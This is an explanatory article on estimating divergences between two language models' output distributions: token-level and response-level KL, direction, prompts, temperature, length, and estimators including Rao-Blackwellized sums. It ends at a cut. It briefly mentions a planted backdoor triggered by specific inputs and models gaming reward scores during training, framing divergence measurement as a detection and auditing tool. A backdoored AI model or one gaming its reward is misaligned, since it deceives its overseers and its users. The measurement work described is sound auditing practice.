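# Measuring how far apart two language models' output distributions are

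## Two language models as two distributions over text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Repeating this step gives a probability for every complete response the model could write. Two versions of a model, such as one before and one after extra training, are therefore two probability distributions over the same set of texts, and the distance between the distributions measures how differently the two versions write. P denotes the reference model, which is the starting point, and Q denotes the model compared with it. The distance does not measure quality. For example, a developer who has just trained a model to refuse dangerous requests hopes for a large distance on those requests and a small one everywhere else.

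### From a context to a whole response

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the input is the context: the prompt plus whatever the model has already written in reply. The network computes one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the probability of token i, with logits z and a setting T known as the temperature, as

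p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Lowering the temperature T shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. For example, a model that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1 gives them about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, unless two tokens tie for most likely.

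Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "So long and thanks for" to illustrate how a language model generates text and assigns it a probability. Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. It samples one token from this distribution, here "all", adds it to the context, and computes a new distribution in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

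Products like this shrink quickly, so software works with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of a probability. A certain outcome has a log-probability of 0, and any less likely outcome has a negative one. Multiplying probabilities becomes adding log-probabilities. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for users of Google's models, a model classifies a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. It gives "Neutral" a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which convert to 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. The remaining 1% or so belongs to tokens not listed.

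Multiplying the token probabilities through to the end of the text gives the probability of an entire response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define a language model this way, as a distribution over all finite strings. Their product has one extra factor, the probability that the model stops there, represented by a special end-of-string symbol. Without it, a model that stops after one sentence and a model that continues for a page could look identical if they agreed on the first sentence.

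The product of token probabilities has to match the way the model samples. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) computes response probabilities token by token and notes that the formula needs adjusting for other sampling methods. This is easy to get wrong because log-probabilities conventionally describe sampling at temperature 1, while a service may well generate text at another temperature. In any comparison, "the model" means the weights, the sampling settings, and any hidden instructions the service puts before the user's prompt.

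### Why anyone compares two variants

The most common reason to measure how far apart two models are is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data or for new behavior. Developers who train a model on human preferences usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, because without it the model can learn to earn high reward scores while its writing gets worse. Amini and colleagues list a second use, which is to check after training that the model has stayed close to the original.

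The same question comes up when compressing a model. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it takes less memory and computation to run, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In both cases the goal is for the compressed model Q to write like the original model P, so the distance between them directly measures how far the compression falls short.

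People who rent a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet, cannot see exactly what is running. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared text from commercial copies of Meta's publicly released Llama models with text from Meta's own weights. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 hosted copies, or endpoints, had a different output distribution. Chauvin and colleagues later queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected but unconfirmed changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

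*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok. It also cites a set of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The last reason is to check for hidden behavior. An insider or a compromised supplier could plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Comparing the model with a clean copy is one way to look for it.

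An ordinary benchmark is not enough to compare two models' full output distributions. Gao and colleagues point out that benchmark audits typically take the model's most probable token at every step, which tests only whether the two models agree on that token. Users mostly sample, so they also see less probable tokens.

### Four numbers for one pair of distributions

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, then at one position in a response P might give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Q might give them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both models rank A first, so an audit that always takes the top token would find no difference at this position.

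The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

For each outcome y, the logarithm measures how much more likely y is under P than under Q, and the sum weights this by the probability of y under P. Swapping the two models gives KL(Q‖P), which weights by the probability under Q instead.

| Token | P | Q | ln(P/Q) | P × ln(P/Q) | Q × ln(Q/P) | Gap between P and Q |
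|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3365 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4055 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6931 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.0851 | 0.0920 | 0.4 |

So KL(P‖Q) is about 0.085 nats and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.092 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Individual terms in the sum can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

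A KL divergence also measures the average evidence each token gives about which model wrote it. Suppose P is generating the tokens, and an observer who knows both distributions tries to identify the model. Each independent draw from this context adds 0.085 nats on average in favor of P. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the observer would need roughly 35 tokens to reach those odds.

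Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two models' probabilities, which is 0.2 here. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the largest difference in probability that the models give to any set of outcomes. Here that set is just A, which has probability 0.7 under one model and 0.5 under the other. If someone sees one token, drawn from P or Q with equal chance, their best guess about which model it came from will be right 60% of the time, which is (1 + 0.2)/2.

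Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their midpoint, M = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). KL(P‖M) is 0.0227 and KL(Q‖M) is 0.0211. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two, about 0.022 nats. Swapping the models doesn't change it, and it can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693.

The bounds matter once a probability falls to zero. Suppose Q never writes C and gives B the extra probability, so that Q = (0.7, 0.3, 0). Total variation is now 0.1, half what it was, Jensen–Shannon is about 0.04, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.12. But KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because P writes C one time in ten and Q never does. Such zeros are common in practice. Many services offer nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total probability, and so gives most of the vocabulary a probability of zero.

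The same formulas apply to whole responses, with y ranging over complete texts instead of single tokens. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines the KL divergence for one prompt and then averages it over a prompt distribution shared by both models. Because the prompts are shared, any divergence comes from how the models respond, but the average still depends on which prompts are used.

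### Why nobody can compute the whole sum

At one position the sum is easy to compute, since Llama 3 has a vocabulary of only 128,256 tokens. At two positions there are already more than 16 billion possible sequences. Gao and colleagues give 250 tokens as a common length for longer responses, and at that length there are about 10^1277 possible sequences, far too many to sum over.

Most of those sequences are gibberish with almost no probability, but leaving them out doesn't help much. If just two tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be about 10^75 responses to add up. In principle, there is also no cap on length, and Amini and colleagues define the sum over the infinitely many strings of finite length. Efficient exact methods exist for some very simple language models (deterministic finite-state automata, which move between a fixed number of states as they read), but there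 is no reason to expect one for a neural network. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence over whole responses have the same problem.

Measuring the divergence is still feasible because each term takes little compute. Scoring one 250-token response requires only the 250 next-token probabilities along it from each model. KL(P‖Q) is an average over text that P generates, so we can estimate it from a sample of P's responses. In practice, response-level divergences therefore have sampling error.

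### Three levels of access

The estimate needs log-probabilities from both models, and these are often unavailable. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues sorts detection methods by whether they require the weights (white-box), log-probabilities (grey-box) or only the output text (black-box). For measuring a distance, the useful distinction is how much of the probability distribution is visible.

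With **full probabilities from both models**, the measurer can read each model's entire next-token distribution at every position of any text, including Q's distributions on text that P generated. The token-level KL can then be computed exactly at each position, up to numerical precision, and sampling error comes only from the choice of texts to average over. A developer checking a fine-tuned or quantized copy on their own machines normally has this access.

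Some APIs offer **partial log-probabilities**, which cover only the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's chat API reference page, *Create chat completion*, gives a maximum of 20 tokens per position, and Dong gives the same limit for Gemini. OpenAI's option also covers only tokens the model has just generated, so it can't be used to get the probability Q assigns to a response written by P.

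Most endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies, don't return even this much. Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach, or 23%. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 per position, xAI 8 and the others 20. Support also varies between models from the same company. Microsoft documentation from the time of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lists log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who had switched reasoning off reported that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per position, while GPT-5.2 gave a server error when asked for two. One of them later got 20 from GPT-5.4, which had failed before. These are user reports, but they are reason enough to test the exact model before planning a measurement around it.

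Claude provides **text only**. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calling Claude through OpenAI's software library, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. Without log-probabilities, the measurer has no log ratios to average. The measurer can still collect many responses from each model and compare the two collections, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that depends on how similar the samples are within and across the collections.

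The less accessible of the two models determines what can be compared. Gao and colleagues had Meta's weights for P and could have computed any probability from them, but the commercial endpoints gave them text, so they compared text.

Chauvin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that testing one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with the text-based test of Gao and colleagues. The log-probability test was also better at detecting changes in 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. In a 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues closed much of that gap using only text. They found prompts on which two tokens nearly tie for most likely, then checked whether the tie broke. This method needs a temperature near zero, but Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any temperature below 1.

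## Fixing what is measured: prompts, contexts, direction and length

Even when the measurer can read every probability from both models, the KL divergence between P and Q has no definite value until the measurer chooses the prompts, the text that supplies the contexts, which model comes first in the formula, the sampling settings, and how to total a quantity that grows with every token. Any of these choices can change the result severalfold for the same two models.

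### Prompts, system prompts and chat templates

The reported KL is an average over prompts, so the mix of prompts determines how much each kind counts. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model by 5 nats on dangerous requests and by 0.1 nats on everything else. The average is about 0.15 nats if 1% of the prompts are dangerous and 2.55 nats if half are.

Averaging over a sample of real user requests gives the average change that users encounter, and a separate average over prompts aimed at one behavior shows how that behavior changed. Someone who cares about both should report both averages. Neither covers a behavior that appears only on rare prompts missing from both sets.

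The text around the prompt also affects the output distribution, even if the weights stay the same. A chat model receives the user's words inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Often a system prompt comes first, with standing instructions from the developer. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* reports two edits to the prompts, adding "Let's think step by step" and repeating the prompt. Each systematically shifted the models' log-probabilities for the same fixed responses.

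Giving P and Q the same token sequence isolates the effect of the weights. Giving each model its own template and system prompt measures the difference between the two products as users see them. Comparing a base model with its chat version is awkward because the base model usually had no training on the template, which will account for some of the distance.

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), a model acts as its own teacher by reading extra hints about each problem. The researchers generated two responses to each of 600 problems from the plain prompt, then rescored the same tokens under the teacher's template with each of five hint packages and, as a control, with no hint. Every package shifted the distribution much more than the template alone did, so the researchers could attribute the additional shift to the hints.

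### The chain rule

The chain rule for KL divergence determines which contexts to use for a response-level KL. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes the rule from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof for language models.

Let c_t be the context at position t: the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the response. The probability of a response is a product over positions, so the log of the ratio between the two models is a sum:

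ln[P(y) / Q(y)] = Σ_t ln[P(y_t | c_t) / Q(y_t | c_t)]

KL(P‖Q) is the average of the left side over responses that P writes, so it is also the sum of the averages of the terms on the right. The term at position t doesn't depend on any later token, so the later tokens drop out of its average. That leaves an average over the context c_t and the next token y_t, both generated by P. Averaging over the next token first, for a fixed context, gives the token-level KL at that context. Therefore

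KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E_{c_t ~ P} [ KL( P(· | c_t) ‖ Q(· | c_t) ) ]

where E_{c_t ~ P} means the average over contexts that P generates. In words, the response-level KL is the sum over positions of the token-level KL, averaged over P's own text.

Responses vary in length. To handle this, *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models before and after reinforcement learning, sets a maximum length and repeats the end-of-sequence token after a response ends. Both models put all their probability on that token at the extra positions, so these add nothing to the sum.

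In KL(P‖Q), the contexts come from P because P is the first model in the formula. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the chain rule ties the source of the contexts to the direction of the divergence. Computing KL(Q‖P) requires token-level divergences in the opposite direction, averaged over text from Q.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response has exactly two tokens, each either A or B. Model P starts with A 90% of the time and model Q 80% of the time. After A, the two models have the same distribution over the second token. After B, P writes A 50% of the time and Q writes it 10% of the time.

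At the first position, the token-level KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.0367 nats. At the second position, it is zero after A and 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.5108 nats, after B. P starts with B with probability 0.1, so the chain rule gives a total of 0.0367 + 0.1 × 0.5108 = 0.0878 nats.

Summing over whole responses gives the same answer. Responses that start with A contribute 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.1060, BA contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.0458, and BB contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.18) = −0.0640. The total is 0.0878.

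The same token-level KLs can be used with a first token drawn from another source, such as Q or a corpus. Q starts with B twice as often as P does, and B might be the first token in half of a corpus's texts.

| Source of the contexts | How often B comes first | Sum of token-level KL(P‖Q) | Sum of token-level KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's samples | 10% | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Q's samples | 20% | 0.139 | 0.118 |
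| Fixed corpus | 50% | 0.292 | 0.228 |

KL(P‖Q) is 0.088 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.118. The corpus estimate of KL(P‖Q) is more than three times too high because too much of the corpus starts with B, where the models disagree most. A corpus that rarely started with B would give an estimate that is too low.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of the contexts and the direction of the KL as separate choices when training a small model to imitate a large one, which gives four well-defined training objectives. Two of these are mixed, with contexts sampled from one model and the KL's expectation taken under the other. People comparing two models can also report the mixed quantities, as long as nobody mistakes them for the KL between the models.

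### What a fixed corpus does measure

Teacher forcing means scoring a fixed text position by position, regardless of what the models would have written. It is the standard way to check quantized models. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports the KL per token between the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a quantized version over 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) also uses WikiText by default, with contexts of up to 512 tokens.

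This method estimates how differently the two models predict the next token of that text. That is the right quantity if the models will mostly process text written by other people, for example to score documents or choose between given answers. The method also suits comparing many copies with one original, since every copy is tested on the same contexts and the original needs to be run only once. It can also cover contexts that neither model would produce unprompted, such as a conversation that a hostile user has steered.

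A fixed text can give the true KL(P‖Q) if P wrote it in response to the chosen prompts. In an alternative protocol, Nikolić and colleagues have the original model answer each prompt, then score that answer with both models. Both models see the prompt as context, but the protocol excludes its tokens from the average. Nikolić and colleagues argue that including them would dilute the result with text the model never had to generate.

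Across 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the choice of text and context length made little difference to how well KL from the original model tracked benchmark scores. The rank correlation was −0.72 on WikiText, with contexts of up to either 512 or 8,192 tokens, and −0.73 on answers to instructions. Wikipedia text therefore worked about as well as answers to instructions for identifying badly damaged copies, but none of these measurements could rank quality among the copies closest to the original.

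A fixed corpus is more misleading when the model has to write at length. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed three Qwen3 models to under three bits per weight, then trained the compressed copies to match the originals' next-token distributions on corpus text. The copies kept 86% of the originals' performance on question answering that only required scoring the given options. They kept 56% on grade-school math, where the original wrote about 130 tokens per answer, and 16% on a competition math test, where it wrote about 3,200.

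The researchers examined the smallest model more closely on 200 harder math problems. The compressed copy hit its token limit on 95% of them, compared with 27% for the original, and 70% of its answers ended in a repeating loop, compared with 12%. Over the first few dozen tokens, the two models had stopped at similar rates.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. A small change in one prediction leads to a different token, which changes the context for every later prediction, until the copy is working from text unlike anything in its training corpus. Longer tasks are often harder too, so the decline with length is not clean evidence for this explanation. But further training on the copy's own text, with feedback from a larger uncompressed Qwen3 model and rewards for correct answers, cut the looping from 70% to 17%. A low KL on Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence that a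 compressed model will behave well in long answers.

### Which model comes first

KL(P‖Q) is large when Q no longer produces some outputs that P does, and KL(Q‖P) is large when Q produces outputs that P rarely or never does.

Suppose P shows some behavior in 1 response out of 10,000, Q shows it in 1 out of 10, and the two models otherwise write alike. KL(P‖Q) is then 0.105 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.596. If P shows the behavior only once in 100 million responses, KL(Q‖P) rises to 1.52 nats, while KL(P‖Q) stays at 0.105. KL(P‖Q) averages over P's responses, so it reflects the new behavior only through the 10% of probability that Q takes from everything else, which contributes ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats.

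Someone who suspects that Q has a new behavior should use KL(Q‖P) and collect text from Q. A thousand responses from Q would contain about a hundred examples of the behavior, while a thousand from P would probably contain none. KL(P‖Q) is better for checking whether a compressed model can still do everything the original did.

The same asymmetry appears in training. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate larger ones on math problems. Minimizing KL(teacher‖student) made the student's predictions more spread out, because this loss heavily penalizes the student for missing any token the teacher might use. Minimizing KL(student‖teacher) made them more concentrated. This held for every teacher, and the direction of the KL had two to three times as much effect as whether the training text came from the student or the teacher.

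If the two models are very close, the direction hardly matters because the two divergences are approximately equal. For larger differences, both are worth computing.

The labels "forward" and "reverse" don't reliably identify the direction of a KL. In work on distillation, forward KL puts the teacher, P, first, so it is KL(P‖Q). The usual penalty in reinforcement learning, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) defines it, puts the model in training first, so it is KL(Q‖P). A KL from a training log and one from a table of quantized models therefore usually have opposite directions. Zucchet and Linderman also note that one 2026 paper on self-distillation reports using reverse KL while its code uses forward KL.

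### Temperature and sampler

Lowering the temperature can increase or decrease a divergence. The three-token distributions from the previous section, P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), have a KL(P‖Q) of 0.085 nats at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it is 0.173, because sharpening both distributions widens the gap between them. As the temperature approaches 0, the KL falls to zero, because both models end up always writing A. If their top tokens had differed, the KL would have gone to infinity.

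Temperature 1 is the natural default for comparing weights because it leaves the models' probabilities unchanged. The deployed settings are better for describing what users see. Meng and colleagues used the deployed settings, computing divergences after nucleus sampling had cut off the unlikely tokens. KL may be undefined after this truncation, so they used Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also checked that their main finding held on estimates of the full distributions.

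The contexts must be sampled with the same settings used to compute the divergences. Text sampled from P at temperature 0.5 does not follow P's distribution at temperature 1, so averaging temperature-1 divergences over it gives a quantity that mixes the two settings.

### Length, sums and means

Every term in the chain rule is zero or positive, so the response-level KL cannot shrink as responses get longer. If two models differ by 0.05 nats at each token, they differ by 0.5 nats over 10 tokens and by 12.5 nats over 250. Truncating responses at a maximum length gives the exact KL between the models' distributions over the truncated text, which is a lower bound on the KL over full responses.

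The sum per response measures how easily an observer could tell the models apart from one complete answer. The mean per token can be used to compare tasks with answers of different lengths. In the two-token example, the sum is 0.088 and the mean is 0.044.

The mean KL per token can be computed by pooling all tokens or by averaging each answer's mean, and the results can differ widely. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with an average KL of 0.2 nats, and another has 990 tokens with an average of 0.01. Pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.012 nats per token, while averaging the two answers' means gives 0.105. Nikolić and colleagues pool the tokens, so long answers count for more. Padding after the end of a response adds nothing to the sum but lowers the mean if the code includes it in the token count.

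A length limit can also bias the mean. Meng and colleagues found that the divergence between a model and its reinforcement-learning version was highest near the start of responses, lower in the middle, and slightly higher again near the end. Stopping the measurement early would therefore give a higher mean than measuring the full responses.

### What a report must state

Published numbers with the same name can measure different things. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports a KL divergence between fine-tuned and pre-trained versions of LLaMA-3-8B. This divergence covers only the first token each model predicts, and only the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model ranks highest, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. That is a reasonable way to study short factual answers, but the result isn't comparable to a response-level KL or a mean KL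 over a corpus.

For someone else to reproduce a number, the report needs to give:

- the exact versions of P and Q, including numerical precision, and both tokenizers if they differ;
- the source and number of the prompts, and the share of each type if the set is a mixture;
- the system prompt and chat template that each model received;
- who wrote the contexts (P, Q or a named corpus) and, for sampled text, how many responses there were per prompt;
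- the formula with the direction written out;
- the temperature and any cutoff such as nucleus sampling, both for generating the text and for the probabilities in the formula;
- the maximum length, whether the end-of-sequence token counts, and whether the average includes the prompt's tokens;
- whether the number is a sum per response or a mean per token, and whether the mean pools all tokens or weights every response equally;
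- the unit, the estimator, and the sampling error.

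## Estimating KL when both models can score the text

Once the prompts, the direction of the KL and the sampling settings are fixed, a modest sample of responses is enough to estimate the KL if log-probabilities are available from both models for any text. Several formulas can compute the estimate from the same sample, and they differ mainly in how noisy they are. In a test on GPT-2, a formula that many training libraries use was about ten times noisier than the simplest one.

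### Sampling, scoring and averaging

To estimate KL(P‖Q):

1. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from P, and keep the token IDs (the numbers that stand for the tokens) instead of the decoded text.
2. Run both models over the same prompt and response by teacher forcing. At each response position, record the log-probability that each model gives to the token that came next, including the end-of-sequence token.
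3. Add up each model's log-probabilities over the response and subtract Q's total from P's. This gives the log-ratio, L = ln[P(y)/Q(y)].
4. Average L over the responses to each prompt, then over the prompts.

For KL(Q‖P), sample from Q and subtract P's total from Q's.

The protocol in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) is worth copying. Re, Ghosh and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no cutoff on unlikely tokens, used 32-bit precision, and gave both models identical token IDs.

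Running the code with P in both roles is a useful check before trusting it, since every log-ratio should then be zero or very close to it. Some bugs pass this test, such as an off-by-one error that reads the probabilities for the wrong token. Checking the average log-probability per token also helps, since it should be reasonable for text that P wrote. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a very large KL during training usually means a bug or a broken model.

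The average in step 4 is the plain Monte Carlo estimate. With M responses to one prompt, it is

(1/M) × Σ L_m

The estimate is unbiased because KL(P‖Q) is by definition the average of L over responses from P. Its variance is Var(L)/M, so sampling four times as many responses halves the standard error.

L is negative for any response that is more likely under Q than under P, so an average over a few responses can be negative even though the KL never is. Replacing negative averages with zero would push the overall estimate up, so it's better to keep them.

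The noise is largest relative to the KL when the models are close. The variance of L is then about twice the KL, for a reason given below, so its standard deviation is about √(2 × KL). At a KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation is 0.1, or 20 times the KL. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 200/KL responses, which is 200 for a KL of 1 nat, 4,000 for 0.05, and 40,000 for 0.005.

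### Schulman's two alternatives

Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), which training libraries still draw on, describes two ways to reduce this noise using the same log-probabilities. The simpler one averages half the squared log-ratio, L²/2, instead of L. This estimate is never negative but is biased.

When L = log(P(y)/Q(y)) is small, the average of L²/2 over responses from P is close to the KL, which is the average of L. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) equals e^(−L), and its average over responses from P is the sum of P × (Q/P), which is the sum of Q's probabilities, or 1. For small L, e^(−L) is about 1 − L + L²/2, so its average can be 1 only if the averages of L and L²/2 are about equal. The KL is then tiny next to the spread of L, so the variance of L is about twice the KL.

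The other alternative is a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average that gets added to an estimate to cancel some of its noise. Schulman used r − 1, whose average is zero. It tends to be high when L is low, so adding it helps. For any weight w, the average of

L + w × (r − 1)

is still the KL. Schulman set w to 1, which has the advantage that the result can never be negative, since ln r is never greater than r − 1.

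Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions with the same variance. The true KL is 0.005 when the means are 0.1 apart and 0.5 when they are 1 apart. The table gives each estimator's bias and the standard deviation of a single draw, both as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Spread, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Spread, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
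| Plain log-ratio | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Half-squared log-ratio | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| Control variate, weight 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

For the close pair, each alternative gets within 10% of the true KL with about 200 draws, while the plain average needs 40,000. For the pair further apart, the half-squared version is 25% too high, and the control variate reduces the noise only slightly. Bell curves aren't much like language models, and a KL of 0.5 nats is small for whole responses.

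The control variate also assumes that r averages 1, which is true only if P can produce every response that Q can. Suppose P's sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, so P never produces responses that have 10% of Q's probability. Then r averages 0.9, and the estimate is 0.1 nats too low. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a token-by-token version, warns that if the tokens don't come from the sampling model, the result is still a nonnegative divergence but no longer estimates either KL. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the code is right.

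### Summing over the vocabulary at each position

All of these estimators use only the probability of the token that P happened to write. But at every position, both networks have also computed the probabilities of all the tokens that P could have written. Amini and colleagues proposed using them. At each context c_t along a sampled response, compute the exact token-level KL over the whole vocabulary, then add up the results:

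R = Σ_t KL( P(· | c_t) ‖ Q(· | c_t) )

The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is the average of R over the sampled responses. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, replacing an estimate with its average given part of the data never makes it noisier.

**It is unbiased.** By the chain rule, the average of R over P's responses is the response-level KL.

**It is never negative.** Every term in the sum is itself a KL divergence, and no KL divergence is negative.

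The earlier two-token example, with a true KL(P‖Q) of 0.088 nats, shows how the estimators behave. (P and Q start with A 90% and 80% of the time, and differ at the second token only after B, where they write A 50% and 10% of the time.) Here are the values that each estimator gives for a single response from P:

| Response | Probability under P | Plain log-ratio | Half-squared | Control variate, weight 1 | Rao-Blackwellized |
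|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | 0.90 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| BA | 0.05 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 | 0.548 |
| BB | 0.05 | −1.281 | 0.820 | 1.319 | 0.548 |
| Average | | 0.088 | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.359 | 0.195 | 0.290 | 0.153 |

The half-squared version is 22% too low here but was too high for the bell curves, so you can't correct its bias without knowing more about the models. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives the same value for BA and BB because it has already averaged over the second token, so its only noise comes from whether the response starts with B. Its variance is 18% of the plain estimator's, so it needs less than a fifth as many responses to reach the same precision.

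Summing over the vocabulary at each position adds little computation. Amini and colleagues show that the computation needed to run the models grows just as fast with response length and vocabulary size as the sum does, because each model already computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. Memory can be a problem, though. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the full table of probabilities for one 250-token response takes about 128 MB per model at 32-bit precision. It's better to compute the token-level KL as the models run and store only one number per position.

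The estimator does need the full next-token distributions from both models. The top 20 log-probabilities from an API are not enough.

### Usually less noisy, but not always

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator can be noisier than the plain one. Amini and colleagues published a proof that it never is, but Re and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the original paper, disproved this in 2026 with a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

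Suppose P writes "ax" half the time and "bx" half the time. Q writes "ax" a quarter of the time, "bx" a quarter of the time and "bz" half the time. Both of P's responses are twice as likely under P as under Q, so the log-ratio is always ln 2, or about 0.693. The plain estimator therefore has zero variance and gives the exact KL from a single response.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator computes the token-level KL at each position of a sampled text and adds up the results. At the first position, P gives a and b a probability of ½ each, and Q gives them ¼ and ¾, so the KL is 0.144. After a, the models agree, so the KL is 0. After b, P always writes x and Q writes it a third of the time, so the KL is ln 3, or 1.099. The estimate is therefore 0.144 when the text starts with a and 1.242 when it starts with b, and each happens half the time. The average is still 0.693, but the standard deviation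 is now 0.549.

The plain log-ratio had two errors that canceled. Starting with b gave a low log-ratio at the first position (−0.405) and a high one at the second (1.099), but the sum was always 0.693. Averaging over the first token removed the low value and left the high one, so the errors no longer canceled.

The Rao-Blackwell theorem applies to each position separately, so each term in the sum is no noisier than before, but it doesn't apply to the sum itself. Each term is averaged given a different stretch of text, which can change how the terms vary together. The published proof doesn't account for this because one step assumes that the positions come from independent responses.

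In practice, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator usually has lower variance than the plain one. Re and colleagues measured both variances for seven pairs of models, one of them at two response lengths, with 512 prompts each. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator had lower overall variance in every comparison. The table shows its variance as a share of the plain estimator's for responses of up to 256 tokens.

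| Models compared | Share of the plain variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before and after tuning for positive film reviews | 0.86 |
| Tülu 3 8B before and after preference training | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after three rounds of preference training | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one round and the next | 0.06 to 0.11 |

For successive rounds of Gemma, the plain estimator would need 9 to 17 times as many responses to match the Rao-Blackwellized one. It makes sense that close models benefit most. If every log-ratio at every token were ten times smaller, the noise of the plain estimator would fall about tenfold. But token-level KLs depend on the square of the log-ratios, so the noise of the Rao-Blackwellized estimator would fall about a hundredfold, as would the KL itself.

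The plain estimator was less noisy on 63 of the 4,096 individual prompts (1.5%). All 63 were in the Tülu 3 comparison, where they made up 12.3% of the prompts. The variances there were estimated from 100 responses per prompt, so some of these cases may be due to chance.

Re and colleagues also offer a safeguard, which is to mix the two estimators:

(1 − a) × plain + a × Rao-Blackwellized

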